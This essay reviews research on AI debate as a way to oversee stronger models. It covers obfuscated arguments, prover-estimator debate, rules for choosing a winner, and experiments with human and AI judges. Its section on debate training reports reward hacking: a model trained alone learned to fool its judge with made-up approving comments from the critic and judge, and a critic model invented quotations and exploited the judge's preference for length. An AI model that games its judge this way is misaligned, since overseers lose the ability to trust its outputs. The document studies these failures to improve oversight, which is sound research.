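In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". In interactive-proof terms, soundness always holds, but completeness needs stability. A false answer earns the prover almost nothing, whether or not its argument is stable. A true answer can also earn too little if the prover knows only unstable arguments for it. The rules cannot tell true answers from false ones when the arguments are unstable, so they reject both.

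The default is therefore "no conclusion", but it applies to a whole training run, not to each question. The prover always answers yes or no. If its average reward reaches the level that honest, stable arguments would earn, developers can trust nearly all of its answers. If the reward stays lower, they have no such assurance about any answer.

Whether "no conclusion" is safe also depends on the question. If engineers ask whether a new design for a chemical plant is safe and get no conclusion, they can keep the old design. If they ask whether the existing plant is dangerous, and the only good argument for closing it is long and fragile, no conclusion may mean that the plant keeps running. The protocol ensures that a false answer is not rewarded, but someone still has to decide what to do without a conclusion.

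Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied to the post that the technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as completeness, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her general assessment.

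She is right about what the protocol leaves unsolved, but how much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that such arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim. A judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, however, and ten studies that share a faulty dataset are closer to one study than to ten. Barnes doubted that stable arguments are always available. For instance, a system that has learned to translate from patterns in large amounts of text may have no step-by-step argument for its translation. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her trials might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

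Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments *should* change their minds. He wondered whether Barnes's real doubt was that the estimator would need too much computing power to be practical. Some of the disagreement comes from the first version's definition of stability, which Barnes read as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition allows errors to accumulate up to the factor ρ, but this weakens the training signal.

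Another reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two systems have the same knowledge and similar computing power, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. Developers can make the two more equal by using two copies of the same model and letting the estimator read the prover's reasoning.

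Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sorting claims by type. Mathematical claims often depend on every step, so debaters could support them with computer-checked proofs. They could use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many noisy observations. Debaters would then no longer have to argue over many of the claims that a single wrong step can undermine. This would not help when a claim depends on a series of human judgements that all have to be right.

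Their guarantee for the estimator also holds only on average over many questions, so it offers little assurance to a person affected by one particular answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with guarantees that hold in the worst case. It handles exactly the same class of stable problems, so Barnes's objection applies to it too.

### Designing the rule for choosing a winner

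The rule that turns arguments into a verdict can also help the judge. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who announces such a rule in advance, knowing that both debaters will choose their arguments to suit it. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 increases, one economist can point to 32 that support his side, and the other can point to 8. The politician has time to check only four examples from each, and all eight that he checks are genuine.

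The politician could break this apparent tie by announcing that she prefers examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to find some that qualify. Heckett and Conitzer generalise this by ranking all possible submissions at random beforehand and letting the higher-ranked one win. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and the one with eight can choose from 70, so the wrong side has the highest-ranked set only about 0.2% of the time. If each economist also knows the other's examples, a more elaborate rule picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

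They also show that a judge sometimes errs less by refusing to name an outright winner. In one of their constructed games, a certain argument is available to the wrong side in 6% of cases and is the right side's only argument in another 4%. If that argument always wins, the judge errs in the 6%. If it always loses, the judge errs in the 4%, and the wrong side switches arguments in the 6% and still wins at least a third of those cases, which adds at least 2 percentage points to the error. No rule that always names a winner gets the error below 5.6%, but a rule that gives each side an even chance in the doubtful pairings has an error of 5%. The coin toss helps here, unlike the lottery in the benefits example, because neither debater can exploit it.

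Finding the best rule is hard, since even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The judge also needs to know beforehand which situations are possible and how likely each one is.

The schemes treat a tie very differently:

| Scheme | When the dispute stays unresolved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | The judge cannot tell who is right | The judge must still pick, unless a system shows that ignorance is justified |
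| Barnes and Christiano's rules | Neither debater will pay to continue | The judge scores the last round |
| Interactive proof | The verifier remains unconvinced | The statement fails |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The critic names no faulty step | The answer stands |
| Prover-estimator debate | Neither system can locate a flaw | The estimator wins |
| Heckett and Conitzer's random ranking | Neither debater offers an argument | Each has an even chance |

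The random ranking works because the truth limits what each economist can submit, and the politician can confirm every example. Obfuscated arguments meet neither condition, because a debater can make as many as it likes for any claim, true or false, and the judge cannot fully check them. A rule that favours the side with more to choose from would then favour whichever side was more willing to invent arguments. The rule is much safer in a dispute like the politician's, which involves only 40 wage increases, all on the public record.

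## AI debate: what experiments show about judges who cannot tell

Experiments on debate mostly use questions whose answers the researchers already know, so they can count how often the judge picks the right side. Most experiments make an unsure judge choose anyway, while others accept a probability or tell the judge to count certain gaps against one side.

### Paying to hear more

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show debate helping judges on a realistic task. Human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and could quote short passages. After each round the judge gave each of the two answers a probability, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear another round. Judges finally favoured the right answer 84% of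 the time, compared with 74% in a *consultancy*, where a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who learned nothing could answer 50% at the start and score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 in consultancies and −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4, so in the last two they would have done better by answering 50% at the start. They were also overconfident when they felt certain. In human debates, 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right.

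Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be much of a problem with these stories, but they considered how to handle debates that no judge can settle. In the worst case, they wrote, a judge could decide only when one side has positively proved its position. This rule loses some of the strength of the original proposal, in which a claim counts as proved if the opponent fails to refute it. They did not compare the two rules experimentally.

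### When the judge has to choose

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who already held an opinion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known topics in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. They had no option to answer that they could not tell. Each chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read one debate and did both again.

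Debate raised the share of judges' choices that were right from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose the false statement more than two times in five. In the consultancy version, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. When the final question was about a related point instead of the one debated, 58.4% of choices were right, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

The judges' confidence ratings show what would have happened if doubtful verdicts had not counted. In a pool of judges from the single-judge and group experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts after a debate were right. Keeping only the 27.6% of verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more raised this to 75%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time. That is slightly better than a default that ignored the judge, which would have been right half the time because every debate had one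 true and one false statement. A default is more attractive when one mistake does more harm than the other. If accepting a false statement is more than three times as bad as rejecting a true one, Kaplan's threshold is above 75%, and even the confident verdicts do not reach it.

AI judges began with much better answers and gained less:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
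| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so the arguments reinforced the belief. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The other three commercial models improved, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved most, still reached only 20.2%. For judges like these, the starting belief works as a presumption that debate rarely overcomes.

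Carro and colleagues used AI panels of three or seven to avoid ties. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved the group's decision. Requiring an AI panel to reach consensus cut its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and from 92.6% to 81.9% among panels whose majority started out right. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, against 5.1% for those in the majority. An odd number of judges and a unanimity requirement both guarantee a result, but the unanimity requirement seems to do so by pressuring dissenters to give in.

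### Doubt that never shows

A default for unresolved disputes works only if the adjudicator notices that the dispute is unresolved. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed 242 explanations that human judges wrote for their verdicts. After accounting for the difficulty of the story, judges who hedged were not clearly more or less likely to be right. In the 196 debates where one debater used an argument that exploited a bias, the judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. On one story about a missing briefcase, only 29% of verdicts were right. Judges who are merely unsure should be right about half the time, so most of these judges had been misled.

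This result is less encouraging than Carro and colleagues' confidence ratings. The two do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different and a number from 0 to 100 may be a better signal than cautious wording. A rule that applied whenever a judge *sounded* doubtful would still miss many of the cases that needed it.

AI judges show a similar pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked at puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. In at least 89% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and checked it only on the proposer's own worked examples. Judges that rejected a right answer also gave detailed arguments, usually based on a slightly wrong rule of their own. Neither kind of mistake shows any doubt that could trigger a default outcome.

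### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A verdict has further consequences in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge's verdict is the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics to train a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model played both "Alice", who wrote a solution, and "Bob", who wrote a critique of it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice won if the judge decided it was, and Bob won otherwise, so Bob never had to offer an answer himself. The judge did not learn during training and did not see the correct answers.

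The judge had to choose either Alice or Bob. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. This turned some of the judge's uncertainty into a divided reward, much like awarding damages in proportion to probability.

When Alice was trained alone with the same judge for comparison, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to fool the judge. Late in training, she was given a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. She assumed that the ninth letter always arrived next, although that letter could already have been typed, and answered 128 instead of 704. She then made up comments in which Bob and the judge approved of her reasoning, and the judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her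 solutions contained such impersonations.

With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.8%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

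Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for most of the damage. A hard-to-follow expert would face the same temptations before the Adelphi panel, but Bob's training actively rewarded him for giving in to them.

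Dividing the reward also had a drawback, because Bob learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, and each vote earned Bob part of the reward. If the whole reward had gone to the side with the majority, most of these objections would have earned nothing.

### A burden rule in the judge's instructions

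Kenton and colleagues' published instructions to the judge include a burden-of-proof rule. Alice may use standard definitions and facts from an ordinary undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If she relies on a more advanced outside result, such as a theorem from a research paper or a published competition solution, she must prove it in full, or the judge must count her solution as incorrect. The judge decides which results are advanced.

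The rule exists because Alice might cite theorems that do not exist, and the judge cannot look them up. It is harsher than an ordinary burden of persuasion because the judge does not consider how likely a theorem is to be true. Alice loses if she cites a real theorem without a proof, just as she would if she had invented it. The rule also conflicts with the main instruction that only the final answer counts, since Alice can give the right answer and still lose. That may be acceptable in training, because Alice would learn to produce more false citations if they won, whereas a strict rule pushes her towards arguments that the judge can check unaided.

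The rule covers only citations. If the judge cannot follow a step that Alice worked out herself, the instructions do not determine who wins. The experiment also does not show how much the rule helped, because the judge had the same instruction in every version. The rule did not stop Alice from fooling the judge in the version where she trained alone.

Bob, the critic, behaved the same way after training under two different sets of instructions. One told him to confirm a correct solution and to attack only errors that changed the answer. The other told him never to suggest that a solution was right, and to direct the judge to its most doubtful part if he found no mistake, so he did not have to name a faulty step. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because his reward was higher whenever Alice lost. A burden of proof written into a debater's instructions will probably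 not last if training rewards the opposite behavior, but it has a better chance in the instructions of a judge that is never trained.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the judge declare a draw. These preliminary runs did no better than training Alice alone. The paper gives no separate figures for these runs, and it is unclear whether the judge declared draws too often or the debaters learned to aim for them.

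### Debaters who misjudge their own case

Several protocols in the previous section rely on a debater to resign, admit ignorance or state an accurate probability. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether language models could judge their own position. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The estimates should have averaged 50%, but they averaged 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

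A debater this confident of winning would seldom resign. The models date from early 2025, and telling them to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence to about three points, so better prompting or training may help. The models also had no incentive to estimate accurately, whereas Barnes and Christiano's scoring would penalize exaggeration.

The experiment also had a jury of six AI judges, who were told to name a winner and not to demand more proof from one side than from the other. The side opposing the motion nevertheless won 71.7% of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain this. Perhaps the judges assumed that whoever proposes a change must justify it, or perhaps it helped that the opposition's closing speech came last. Only 38.3% of the verdicts were unanimous. In seven debates the judges split three to three, and their total confidence scores decided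 the winner. Telling judges to apply equal burdens evidently does not ensure that they do, and policy questions have no answer key to show which verdicts were wrong.

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train the prover and estimator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had described in theory. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long stories. A majority vote of larger models replaced the human who checks the final subclaim. They trained the estimator to match those checks and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes.

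Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and in one published example it put every subclaim near 50%, although it had access to the whole story. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into behaviour that models can learn. They also describe agents that exploit weaknesses or settle into uninformative strategies, but the claim about exploiting weaknesses goes beyond their evidence, since the prover barely changed from its untrained state. Their models may also have been too small to read the stories well, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws.

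The failure was at least safe by the theory's standards, because a reward that low leads to the protocol's default of no conclusion. But if the default applies every time, the protocol doesn't help anyone who needs an answer.

### Too ready to decide

AI systems that decide cases without a debate also often fail to say that they cannot tell. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested four of them on questions about unemployment insurance claims in Colorado, some of which lacked facts needed for a decision. On complete cases they were right 84% to 90% of the time. On incomplete ones, GPT-5.2 declined to decide in 30% of cases, Gemini 3 in 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM in only 8%. The prompt asked for a clear determination, which may have encouraged them to give one. The problem can be corrected, since a system built for the purpose handled 89% of both types correctly.

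Recognising that facts are missing is easier than recognising that an argument is beyond one's ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to the second problem. Baig and colleagues collected 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements, and the test included only preferences they held strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that such researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

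With 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also left out pairs on which the researchers felt unsure, which should have made it easier than real research decisions. When a model must choose one proposal every time, its answers don't show which choices are guesses. If a laboratory used it to allocate money or computing power, the result would depend on whatever influenced the model, such as the order of the proposals or the confidence of their wording.

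### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment appears to change only who wins by default when the judge cannot tell, while keeping the debaters, the judge and the questions the same. The runs that allowed draws come closest. So nobody seems to have measured whether the default affects how often the judge is right, or which side its mistakes favor.

The usual measures would partly hide how a judge decides when in doubt. Kenton and colleagues score their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, in one number. Suppose two judges each assess 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and one is told to accept an answer when in doubt while the other is told to reject it. They could get the same score even though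 the first accepts more wrong answers and the second rejects more correct ones.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept when in doubt | 150 | 50 | 80% | 0.61 |
| Reject when in doubt | 50 | 150 | 80% | 0.61 |

The two judges score the same on both measures, but if accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first judge's mistakes do 1,400 units of harm and the second's do 600. The unemployment study has the same gap, because its accuracy figures do not distinguish claimants wrongly refused from those wrongly paid.

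Researchers could run the comparison fairly simply by adding one sentence to the judge's instructions in Kenton and colleagues' set-up. One version would name Alice as the winner in doubtful cases and the other would name Bob, and the researchers would count the two kinds of mistake separately. They would need to do this during training as well as on finished debates, because whichever side wins the doubtful cases may learn to create doubt.
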